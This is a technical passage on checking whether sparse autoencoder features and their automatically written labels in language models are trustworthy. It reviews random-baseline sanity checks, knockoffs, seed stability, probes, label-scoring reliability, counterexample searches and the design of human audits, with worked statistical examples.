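Good scores on the usual measures of SAE quality don't rule out these faults. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial states from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time and some far more common than others. All four SAE designs they trained explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

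They then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some parts random. The table gives results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. Classification accuracy measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a text's language, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures how well swapping features changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

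| SAE | Variance explained | Classification accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random directions for deciding when features fire | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with near-random decoder directions also got an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

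Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline matches them on every measure. In their significance tests across several layers and models, the trained SAEs explained more variance in all 30 comparisons, classified better in 21 and edited better in 20. Training also had plenty of room to add something meaningful to the near-random directions. The researchers required each direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a concept perpendicular to that starting point. Even so, an SAE with entirely random decoder directions came close to the trained SAEs on classification, so a good classification score is weak evidence that any particular feature belongs to the model.

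In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead. They trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. The automatically generated labels for features from both often scored similarly, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that kept the trained model but replaced its input vectors with new random noise for each occurrence of a word.

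A random network has learned nothing about rivers but still responds consistently to the word "river", and an SAE can find a feature for that. Features from the random networks mostly fired on one word or a few, in both early and late layers. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words. A high-scoring label can therefore accurately describe when a feature fires without being evidence that the model learned the concept. The risk of mistaking one for the other is greatest for features that fire on a single word. If the "rivers" feature fires mostly on the word "bank", a random network could well have a feature like it.

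### What "real" means in the knockoff method

An SAE has so many features that some will match almost any concept by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called knockoffs to limit these false discoveries when looking for features related to whether a film review is positive or negative.

1. Record the activations of the 512 most active features in a layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from reviews.
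2. Generate a fake twin, or knockoff, for each feature. The twins imitate the correlations among the real features, but the procedure doesn't use the reviews' ratings to make them.
3. Fit one model that predicts the rating from all 1,024 columns. For each feature, subtract the size of its twin's weight from the size of its own to get a score W.
4. Select the features whose W is at least t, where t is the smallest value that satisfies

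$$\frac{1 + \#\{W \le -t\}}{\#\{W \ge t\}} \le 0.1$$

A feature that adds nothing about the rating is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so the number of large losses estimates how many large wins are due to chance. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features reached it. At most 11 features can have lost by that much, because (1 + 11)/129 is 0.093 and one more loss would bring the ratio above 0.1.

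"Real" here means that a feature helps to predict the rating even when the other 511 are known. The model may not use such a feature, as Enkhbayar acknowledges, and the feature's label may be wrong. A feature for film titles might detect titles reliably without helping to predict whether a review is positive, so the paper has not justified treating the remaining 383 features as noise or spurious correlations.

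The 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false. The method also assumes the researcher knows how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar used a normal distribution, which is a poor fit for numbers that are never negative and often exactly zero. Knockoffs are useful for shortlisting features to study, but they can't show whether one activation on one sentence is an error.

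### The checks in order

Suppose again that the "rivers" feature fires on "bank" in "She went to the bank to ask about a loan." An investigator can first examine the SAE as it is, then vary it, and finally compare it with the model's own state.

**Checking for a more specific feature.** The investigator can list the other features that fire on the same word. If the expected feature did not fire, but a narrower one did and its direction includes the missing concept, the expected feature's silence is not evidence of a model error. Ablating the narrower feature can confirm that it supplies the concept, but not at every layer. Chanin and colleagues could not use ablation on the original word after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model had already copied the word's first letter to a later position. If a feature fires unexpectedly, the other features help the investigator interpret it. For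 example, if a "financial institution" feature fires strongly on "bank" and a "rivers" feature fires only faintly, the investigator can say that the model's internal state may contain something related to rivers, but not that the model has mistaken the lender for a riverbank.

**The input can be reworded**, with some versions keeping the word "bank" and others replacing it, for example with "lender". If the feature fires in every version that contains "bank" and no others, it probably tracks the word, and the fault is more likely in the label. If it fires in only some of the versions that keep the word, its score before the cut-off can help explain why. If the score stays steady but its rank falls, other features have displaced it, and the original firing can't support a claim about how the model understood the sentence. A feature that still fires after most rewordings is stable enough to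 investigate further, although a mixed feature can be stable too.

One check is to retrain the SAE with another seed or width. The seed sets the SAE's random starting point, which can greatly affect the features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 smaller SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average, counting a cosine similarity of 0.7 as a match. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none.

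If the "rivers" feature has no counterpart in other runs, the investigator shouldn't base a claim on it alone, though it may not be pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features together covered much the same region of the model's state space in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. Removing these features had little effect on the model's predictions, which is another reason to doubt an error claim that depends on one of them.

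If a counterpart exists and also fires on "bank", the firing isn't an accident of one training run. It could still come from absorption or mixing, since training rewards both and every seed may produce them. Comparing SAEs that differ in the number of features, or in how many can fire, is a better test for those faults. Public sets such as Gemma Scope include SAEs with different settings for the same layer, so it may not be necessary to train new ones. If "rivers" fires on the loan sentence only in SAEs that let few features fire, mixing is the likely explanation. A wider SAE may separate two concepts that a narrower one has merged, but it isn't necessarily more trustworthy, because absorption is more common in wider SAEs.

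**A linear probe or raw neurons can provide a check on the SAE.** The investigator can train a probe on the model's full state, using sentences that people have classified by the written standard and leaving out the disputed one. The training set should include many sentences about lenders that contain the word "bank", so that the probe can't succeed by recognising the word. No Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested matched a linear probe at identifying first letters, so a probe that does well on new sentences deserves more trust than a single feature. If the probe finds no river in the loan sentence, the investigator should withdraw the claim that the model represented one until other evidence supports it. If the probe finds one, the SAE is no longer the only evidence, though the model may not use this information. A group of neurons that responds both to rivers and to the loan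 sentence would provide similar support, because neurons are parts of the model itself.

**Inspect the remainder.** An investigator can divide a linear probe's score among the SAE's constant, its features and the remainder e. If p is the probe's direction, then

$$p \cdot h = p \cdot b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i \, (p \cdot d_i) + p \cdot e$$

In this example with invented numbers, a positive score means "river". The disputed feature contributes 0.9, the other features −0.5 and the constants −0.2, for a total of 0.2. The remainder, which the SAE leaves out, contributes −0.8 and brings the full score to −0.6. The SAE's features therefore indicate a river when the model's actual state does not, which would be enough to reject the claim of a model error at this layer.

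If the remainder contributes almost nothing, the investigator can be more confident that the SAE hasn't left out contrary evidence. This isn't proof, because a linear probe could miss non-linear structure, which the remainder may have according to Engels and colleagues (cited in *Sparse but Wrong*). Since the probe could miss something, later experiments should add the remainder back when they change a feature, as Chanin and colleagues did. Otherwise the output may change because part of the model's state is missing, and the investigator could wrongly attribute the change to the feature.

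## Testing the automatically written label

If the "rivers" feature still fires on "bank" after the checks on the SAE, and a linear probe on the model's full state gives the same result, the activation probably reflects something in the model. But the label "rivers" came from a language model that read about ten passages, and may not describe what the feature responds to.

### How a language model writes and scores a label

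*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of automated interpretation in which a language model labels a feature after reading the ten passages, out of 10,000, that activate it most strongly. Each passage is 32 tokens long, and the prompt tells the model to say when the pattern is unclear. A language model is then given the label but not the activations, and tries to predict where the feature fires. The score measures how accurate the predictions are.

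Three kinds of prediction are common:

- **Simulation:** the language model predicts how strongly the feature fires, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.
- **Detection:** the language model reads ten passages on which the feature fires strongly and ten random ones on which it doesn't fire, and decides which of them fit the label. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.
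- **Fuzzing:** each passage has some tokens marked, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some passages the marks are in the wrong place.

A label can score highly even when the predictions based on it miss the activation in dispute. Suppose the "rivers" feature has activations of 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 4 on the six words of "She walked along the river bank". A language model using the label predicts 10 for "river" and 0 for everything else. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.88, even though the model predicted no activation on "bank".

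### A good score with 100 firings outside the label

Detection has another weakness because it tests equal numbers of passages where the feature fires and passages where it doesn't. For example, a hypothetical feature might fire on 1,000 of 100,000 passages, with a label that fits 900 of those and 4,950 of the other 99,000.

| | Label fits | Label doesn't fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
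| Feature is silent | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

The label is right about 90% of the firing passages and 95% of the silent ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{900}{1{,}000} + \frac{94{,}050}{99{,}000}\right) = 92.5\%$$

For yes-or-no answers, this equals the detection score. It would be an excellent result, since van der Ben and colleagues report average detection scores between 0.61 and 0.69 for Pythia-160M.

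The label does not fit 100 of the feature's 1,000 firings, and the feature fires on only 900 of the 5,850 passages that fit the label, or 15%. This low sensitivity would not show up in a balanced test. With 1,000 firing and 1,000 silent passages, the label would fit 900 of the firing passages and about 50 of the silent ones, so the feature would seem to fire on 95% of the passages that fit. The rate is much lower in ordinary text because there are 99 silent passages for every firing one, so the label's 5% error rate on silent passages adds up to 4,950 passages.

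A feature that makes no errors could produce the same table, even though counting every mismatch as a model error would give 5,050 errors. Suppose the feature fires on exactly the 1,000 passages that fit its label, and the language model scoring it wrongly rejects 10% of fitting passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. The scorer would then accept 900 of the firing passages and 4,950 of the silent ones, as in the table. The 100 firings on passages the scorer rejected could also mean that the label is slightly too narrow, or that the SAE has mixed in another concept. The score is the same in all these cases, so someone has to read the 100 passages to tell them apart.

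### An early audit of the best-scoring labels

Labels with high scores have had large errors from the start. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write and score labels for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 labels from the top-scoring 0.6%, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

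To test each label, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted it, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. The neurons fired on 64% of the fitting examples, and only 50% of their firings fitted the label. (The paper calls these figures precision and recall, respectively, but this report calls them sensitivity and precision.) One neuron labelled as responding to four-digit years did not fire on "2003" in a test sentence but fired in a sentence about redesigning a website.

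Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect score. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring test used five passages with top activations and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages does, so the test will almost never reveal that the neuron misses half of what its label covers. Writing test sentences from the label exposes the problem because some of them will contain "2001".

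The percentages are out of date because they describe single neurons with labels written by a 2023 model. SAE features tend to score better than neurons, and stronger language models write better labels. Any test that uses a few top passages and a few random ones still has the sampling problem.

### How far a score depends on the pipeline

If a score measured a property of the feature, it should stay much the same when researchers repeat the test with other examples. Van der Ben and colleagues checked this on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a larger open model, by changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation:

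$$ICC = \frac{\sigma^2_{between}}{\sigma^2_{between} + \sigma^2_{within}}$$

The numerator is how much scores differ between features, and the denominator is that plus how much one feature's scores differ between runs. A value near 1 means that the score depends mostly on the feature. Values below 0.5 conventionally count as poor, and an estimate can fall slightly below zero when one feature's scores vary as much as the scores of different features. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus. Purity is an additional measure of whether the feature is more active on passages that clearly express the label's concept than on passages that don't.

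| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

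Rewording a label had little effect on its scores, except the fuzzing score, but drawing a different ten examples from the feature's 100 strongest passages had a large effect. For one Pythia feature, simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73 across five draws, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. The five draws led to nearly identical labels, so the variation must have come from the scoring.

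Rankings were just as unstable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, which is an average of 0.4 features for a pool of 250.

Some of the variation between text collections may be legitimate, because a feature for legal language will do badly on computer code. But agreement was also poor between the Pile and C4, and this explanation is less convincing there because both are large mixed collections of mostly web text.

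The study's main conclusion is that pipeline choices explain more of the variance in scores than SAE design does. SAE design accounted for 3% or less of the variance in every case except detection on Apertus, for which the paper gives 11% in one place and 15% in another. That inconsistency is one reason I would not rely on the exact percentages. Another is that the paper describes average scores as mostly stable, yet Pythia's average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another.

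If each draw only added independent noise to each feature, an average over about 240 features should hardly change. Something must have shifted many scores together, and the paper doesn't explain what. The paper also describes simulation as predicting the activation on every token, but its printed prompt is for one number per piece of text, so the simulation results may not carry over to the usual version of simulation.

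Scores from small samples would vary by chance even in a flawless pipeline. If a label fits 90% of a feature's strong firings, it will fit all ten sampled passages in 35% of samples and eight or fewer in 26%. Anyone relying on a single feature's score should therefore use more than ten passages, repeat the sampling several times and report the range of scores.

### Labels written from a feature's effects

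These scores all test whether a label predicts when the feature fires. A label can also describe how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to write such labels.

The cheaper way needs no text at all. A language model's last step multiplies its final state by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Applying the same step to the feature's own direction $d_i$ shows which tokens the feature favours directly:

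$$s = W_U \, \mathrm{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

The model applies LayerNorm, a rescaling, before this step. A language model then reads the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and writes a label. The other way is to run the model on 32 random snippets of text while holding the feature at a high value, and record which tokens' scores change most on average.

One of their features fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, and strengthening it makes the model write about war. An input-based label would be something like "business competition", and an output-based one "war". Both are correct, and together they suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts where people talk about trade wars and bidding wars. Someone who knew only the output-based label might see the feature fire on a report about a takeover and conclude that the model had misclassified the takeover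 as a battle.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested input-based and output-based labels on both inputs and outputs. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, a language model read three sets of generated text, one produced while strengthening the feature and two while strengthening random features, and had to pick the set that matched the label. Input-based labels did better on the input test and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by up to 15–30%. Combining the two kinds usually worked best. The input test is lenient, since a label can pass even if the feature activates on several sentences that it shouldn't.

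The two kinds of label can disagree because earlier layers determine when a feature fires and later layers determine its effect. Other disagreements come from the methods used to write the labels. Applying the final step directly to a feature's direction skips the layers in between, which may use the feature differently. Holding a feature at a high value everywhere can push the model into states it rarely enters.

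An output-based label would help to interpret the "rivers" feature's firing on "bank". If the feature promotes "loan" and "account", the label "rivers" is probably wrong or incomplete. If it promotes "shore" and "fishing", a model error becomes more likely, but this still needs to be tested on the sentence itself.

In *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues trained a language model to label a feature from its direction alone. Its labels agreed with existing ones for 3.9% to 80.5% of features, depending on the model, the layer and the test set. Meng and colleagues point out that the existing labels aren't ground truth. They also trained the system on labels written from top passages, so it may have learned to reproduce that method's mistakes, and its agreement with such a label is not independent confirmation.

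### Looking for counterexamples on purpose

Random passages seldom contain the cases that would refute a label, so constructing those cases is more efficient. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) constructed such cases for features that supposedly represent reasoning.

Researchers usually find reasoning features by comparing activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text and keeping the features that differ most. But written reasoning is full of words like "wait", "therefore" and "let", so this method would also select a feature for one of those words.

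Ma and colleagues argue that SAE training favours features for such words. Suppose that a model's state during reasoning has one fixed direction for the word "wait", with strength 1, and that everything else about the reasoning varies from text to text and is spread over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. The two parts have about the same total length. In their simplified model, the penalty on activation subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.3, from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The "wait" direction keeps a strength of 0.7, and the other 100 strengths usually all become zero. This shows how an SAE could represent the word without the reasoning. However, the example assumes that the SAE's directions are already given and that the reasoning has no recurring pattern. Real SAEs learn their directions and might find such patterns.

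For each combination of model, layer and reasoning data set, the researchers started with the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most. They then inserted a few of these into 500 passages of ordinary text, for example three words at the start or one three-word phrase in the middle, and compared the feature's activations with those on 500 unaltered passages. They tried eight ways of inserting words and classified each feature by the one with the largest effect.

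They measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups:

| Cohen's d | Required p-value | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | below 0.01 | Token-driven |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 | Partially token-driven |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 | Weakly token-driven |
| Anything else | – | Context-dependent |

In the 14 main set-ups, which used two Gemma 3 models and a version of DeepSeek-R1, between 45% and 90% of the candidates fell into one of the three token-driven classes.

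That range depends heavily on the lowest threshold. If activations followed a normal distribution, an effect of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage has a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, against 50% with no effect and 71% with an effect of 0.8. If only effects of at least 0.8 count, the range falls to 23–66%. In two older Gemma 2 models, 43–56% of candidates reacted at all, and at most 8% reacted that strongly. Using the best of eight insertion methods probably produced few false alarms, because an effect of 0.2 is about three standard errors with groups this large. But it means that a feature counts as token-driven even if only one kind of insertion affects it.

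The sizes of the activations support the same conclusion. For one layer of the larger Gemma 3 model, inserting words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that the features reached on real reasoning. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half of the 144 reached on real reasoning. Inserting a few words was often enough to produce some activation, but not always as much as real reasoning did.

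### Why none of 248 features passed

For up to 20 of the context-dependent features in each set-up, Ma and colleagues used a more flexible search. Gemini 3 Pro read the feature's strongest passages and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of text:

- Ordinary text that fitted its proposal but contained no reasoning. This counted as a false positive if the activation exceeded half of the feature's maximum on reasoning text.
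- Rewordings of real reasoning that kept the content and changed the style. These counted as false negatives if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Each round produced five texts of each kind. The search stopped after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then made a final classification. It classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them.

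For example, one feature fired on a child's division problem written as "First, I should consider…" and on instructions for assembling a bookshelf in the same first-person style. It did not fire on a plainer solution to a problem about sharing 17 sweets between two children. Gemini concluded that the feature detects someone announcing their next steps. This label is better than "reasoning" because it predicts all three results.

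The general conclusion is less secure. To count as genuine, a feature had to fire reliably on reasoning, not fire on phrases that merely sound like reasoning, and stay stable when someone reworded the text. These criteria exclude a feature that responds to both reasoning and its typical phrases, although such a feature might still carry information about reasoning. They also exclude a feature for one kind of step, such as checking a result, if the rewording dropped that step. Finally, they exclude any feature that fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific feature fires instead (absorption), which would be a fault of the SAE rather than the label.

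Some counterexamples are also debatable. The bookshelf text involves working out which board goes at the bottom, and another supposedly reasoning-free text involves working out which car tyre looks low. Many people would call that simple reasoning. Gemini wrote the examples, labelled their contents and produced the verdict, so a mistaken definition of reasoning could have affected every stage.

A search like this can also reject a good feature. If a feature misfires on just 10% of the texts designed to fool it, a full search of ten rounds and 50 attempts would still find at least three false positives 89% of the time. In Ma and colleagues' statistics for 153 features, though, three-quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, so at least three of at most ten attempts succeeded. That is hard to explain if most of the features were nearly perfect. But Ma and colleagues don't report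 running the search on a feature already known to be genuine, so we don't know how often such a feature would pass.

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. They don't rule out features that mix reasoning with typical phrases, or reasoning spread across many features or stored in a non-linear form. Their results are good evidence against calling a feature "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning text, but not evidence that the models don't represent reasoning. If a feature with that label fires on a recipe, there is reason to doubt the label before suspecting a model error.

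### Changing one thing at a time

A language model that writes counterexamples usually changes many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what the feature responded to. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect. In the synCUB collection, an image-editing model changes one attribute of a bird, such as making a solid breast pattern spotted, while keeping its pose and background. In synCOCO, the model removes one kind of object, such as an umbrella, from a busy scene. A classifier checked the edits, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand.

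They first matched SAE features to human annotations of ordinary photographs, allowing up to three features per attribute. They then measured how the matched features changed between the two images of a pair:

$$\text{score} = \Delta_{add} - \Delta_{rem}$$

Here $\Delta_{add}$ is the average change in the features for the attribute the edit added, counting 1 when they switch on and −1 when they switch off, and $\Delta_{rem}$ is the same average for the attribute it removed. Suppose 100 edits turn solid breasts into spotted ones. If the "spotted" features switch on in 50 pairs and off in 5, $\Delta_{add}$ is 0.45. If the "solid" features switch off in 40 and on in 10, $\Delta_{rem}$ is −0.30, and the score is 0.45 − (−0.30) = 0.75 out of a possible 2. synCOCO only removes objects, so its $\Delta_{add}$ is set to zero.

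Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, as expected. Trained SAEs that matched the annotations well didn't always respond well to the edits. For TopK SAEs on bird images, the match improved as the number of features rose to 2,048, while the score on the edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. A feature that matches "spotted breast" in ordinary photographs may be responding to something that tends to accompany spots, such as the shape of a particular species, in which case it won't change when only the spots do.

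These results cover image models, and they depend on the quality of the annotations. An editing model may also alter details that nobody checked. But the method carries over to text, where a writer can control the changes more exactly. Four sentences would separate the word "bank" from the idea of a river:

| | "Bank" | Another word |
|---|---|---|
| Money | To borrow money, she went to the bank. | To borrow money, she went to the lender. |
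| Water | To catch fish, she went to the bank. | To catch fish, she went to the shore. |

If the feature fires on the last word of both sentences in the left column and neither in the right, it tracks the word "bank". If it fires on both sentences about fishing and neither about money, the label "rivers" is at least roughly right. If it fires on every sentence except the one about the lender, the SAE may have combined the word "bank" and the idea of rivers in one feature. A real test would need dozens of such sets, with different words and settings.

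The clue has to come before the word being tested, because most language models process text from left to right. In "She went to the bank to ask about a loan", the activation on "bank" depends only on "She went to the bank", which could be about a river. A weak "rivers" activation there may be a reasonable response to an ambiguous word. It would be more suspicious if it persisted on "loan".

### When to rewrite the label

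Anyone can explain away a real error by stretching the label to cover it, so the decision to rewrite should rest on other passages.

1. Set the disputed passage aside. Collect about 50 other firings at random, all about as strong as the disputed one, and check how many fit the label. If all 50 do, the true share of exceptions at that strength is probably below 6%.
2. If some don't fit, look for one simple description that covers both these and the firings that do. "The edge of a body of water" would be acceptable for a feature that also fires on quays and beaches. "Rivers, and also these four sentences" would not.
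3. Test the old and new labels on fresh passages, including ones written to refute each of them and pairs that differ in one respect. Count both the firings that a label fails to cover and the fitting passages on which the feature stays silent, since a very broad label would cover every firing.

If the new label predicts the fresh passages better, the investigator replaces the old label and has to write a new standard from the new one before returning to the disputed activation, which may turn out to be correct. If the old label predicts better and the disputed activation is a rare exception to it, the label is probably right, and the activation may still be a model error. If neither label predicts well, the investigator doesn't know what the feature stands for and has no basis for calling any of its activations wrong.

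## Having people audit features

A language model can check a label against thousands of passages, but its mistakes may resemble those of the language model that wrote the label, so people still need to read some of the passages where a feature fires. Their judgments are useful only if the readers all answer the same question and the investigator measures how often they agree.

### What to ask an auditor

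"Auditing a feature" can mean at least three things, and the same feature may pass one kind of audit and fail another. One example is the "rivers" feature, which fires on "bank" in a sentence about a loan.

- **Does this firing fit the label?** It doesn't, because the sentence is about a lender.
- **Is the label a good summary of the feature?** It may be, if nearly all of the feature's other firings are on text about rivers.
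- **Is the feature relevant to the task?** If the task is to sort a bank's mail into complaints and enquiries, it isn't. This is true even when the feature fires correctly on a letter about a flooded riverside branch.

Only the first question is about whether an activation is wrong. The second helps decide how much weight to give the answer to the first. The third is about what the model ought to use, so auditors who mark a feature as irrelevant haven't found an error in it. The best-known human audits of features used the third question, but people sometimes cite those audits as if they had used the first.

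### Setting up the audit

For the first question, each auditor reads a passage with one word marked and decides whether it meets the written standard. Auditors shouldn't know how strongly the feature fired, what the model answered or what the other auditors decided. The disputed passage should be mixed with the rest, because an auditor who can identify it will look harder for a reason to call it an error.

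The sample should cover the whole range of activations. Simon and Zou (2024) used a suitable scheme for a protein model in *InterPLM*, although a language model read the examples instead of a person. They divided each feature's activation range into ten equal bins and took at least two proteins from most bins and about ten from the top one. They also included ten random proteins on which the feature didn't fire.

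If auditors read equal numbers of weak and strong firings, they need to reweight the results before calculating precision. Suppose a feature has 900 weak firings and 100 strong ones, and auditors read 50 of each. The label fits 10 of the weak firings and 48 of the strong ones, or 58% overall. But weak firings are nine times as common, so the feature's precision is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 96%, or about 28%.

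The strongest examples can also leave out part of what a feature responds to. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied a Gemma-2-2B feature for which a public website listed 45 examples, most of them the word "the". When they tried nearly every token in the model's vocabulary, the feature fired on 22, none of which appeared in the listed examples. The 22 included the Italian "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the". An auditor who had seen only the listed examples could easily have called a firing on "nella" an error.

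Passages where the feature doesn't fire serve as controls. If auditors say the label fits 40% of them, the label is too loose or the auditors aren't reading carefully. Some controls should be near misses, such as sentences about lakes for a "rivers" feature, since random passages are too easy to reject.

Auditors also need the right amount of context. An auditor who has read on to "about a loan" has seen text that wasn't available to the model when it processed the word "bank". One solution is to ask the auditor twice whether the feature fits, first with the text up to the marked word and then with the whole passage. If the answer changes from "could be a river" to "not a river", the river feature's firing on "bank" shouldn't count as an error.

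At least two people should judge every passage, and they should be able to answer "unsure". Without that option, they have to guess in doubtful cases, and the guesses look like real judgments in the results. The investigator can calculate precision twice, counting the unsure cases first as fitting and then as not fitting. If the two calculations lead to different conclusions, the audit hasn't settled the question.

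### Why 90% agreement can be poor

Suppose two auditors judge 100 firings, and each calls 10 of them errors.

| | Second auditor: error | Second auditor: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor: error | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First auditor: no error | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 firings, which sounds good. But two people who each said "no error" 90% of the time at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

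$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.44 in the table is worrying because when the first auditor calls a firing an error, the second agrees only half the time. Errors are usually the rare category, so raw agreement mostly reflects the easy cases.

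Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If both auditors had called half of the firings errors, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. An investigator should therefore publish the whole table along with the kappa. A high kappa doesn't show that the auditors are right, since they may misunderstand the standard in the same way.

### How well auditors agree

Liu and colleagues' study shows how much agreement depends on the question. They built an AI agent that describes what makes a feature fire, what the feature promotes in the output, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs then judged 40 features independently, without seeing the system's scores. They rated how plausible the stated connection was from 1 to 5, and classified it as one of three types:

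- **Equivalent:** the feature responds to and promotes the same concept, such as building materials and words like "mortar".
- **Shift:** the concepts differ but have a clear link, such as tourism and the names of destinations.
- **Break:** the evidence shows no link, as with a feature that fires on "progress" and promotes British spellings.

| Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is the connection plausible (a rating of at least 4)? | 92.5% | 0.826 |
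| Which type of connection is it? | 70.0% | 0.576 |

The second question is harder because its categories have unclear boundaries. Someone could reasonably say that tourism and "Malibu" belong to the same concept. The 70% also comes from only 40 features, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. The paper's finding that 70.7% of features are not equivalent depends on the distinction that the two experts often drew differently. Liu and colleagues classified those features using a language model and their own review, so a different team might get a noticeably different percentage.

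*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement on an easier question. For each of 30 features, three people studied examples, wrote a description and predicted which of 15 new passages would make the feature fire. GPT-5-mini judged features in the same way, and its predictions matched a person's 97.3% of the time on average.

Jin and colleagues don't give a kappa, but the agreement is probably not due to chance. Even if both sides had answered "won't fire" 90% of the time, 97.3% agreement would give a kappa of 0.85. The scores derived from people and from the model had a lower correlation, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators. This may be partly because most features score above 90%, which leaves little variation to correlate, and because one different prediction out of 15 changes a feature's score by almost 7 points.

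The study supports using a language model to audit routine passages. It provides less evidence about disputed activations, which are disputed because they are unusual. An investigator who wants to replace auditors with a language model should measure agreement between the two separately on borderline passages.

Some published comparisons don't measure agreement on individual features. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4o sort 100 features into low-level, high-level and "undiscernible". The share in each category was nearly identical, which the researchers took as strong agreement. But two raters could each put 50 features in the first category, 40 in the second and 10 in the third, and still disagree about every feature. Shi and colleagues also found that most interpretability scores from people and GPT-4o differed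 by less than 2 points on a 5-point scale. That is better evidence because it compares scores for the same features, but a 1-point difference is large on that scale.

### Salient ImageNet

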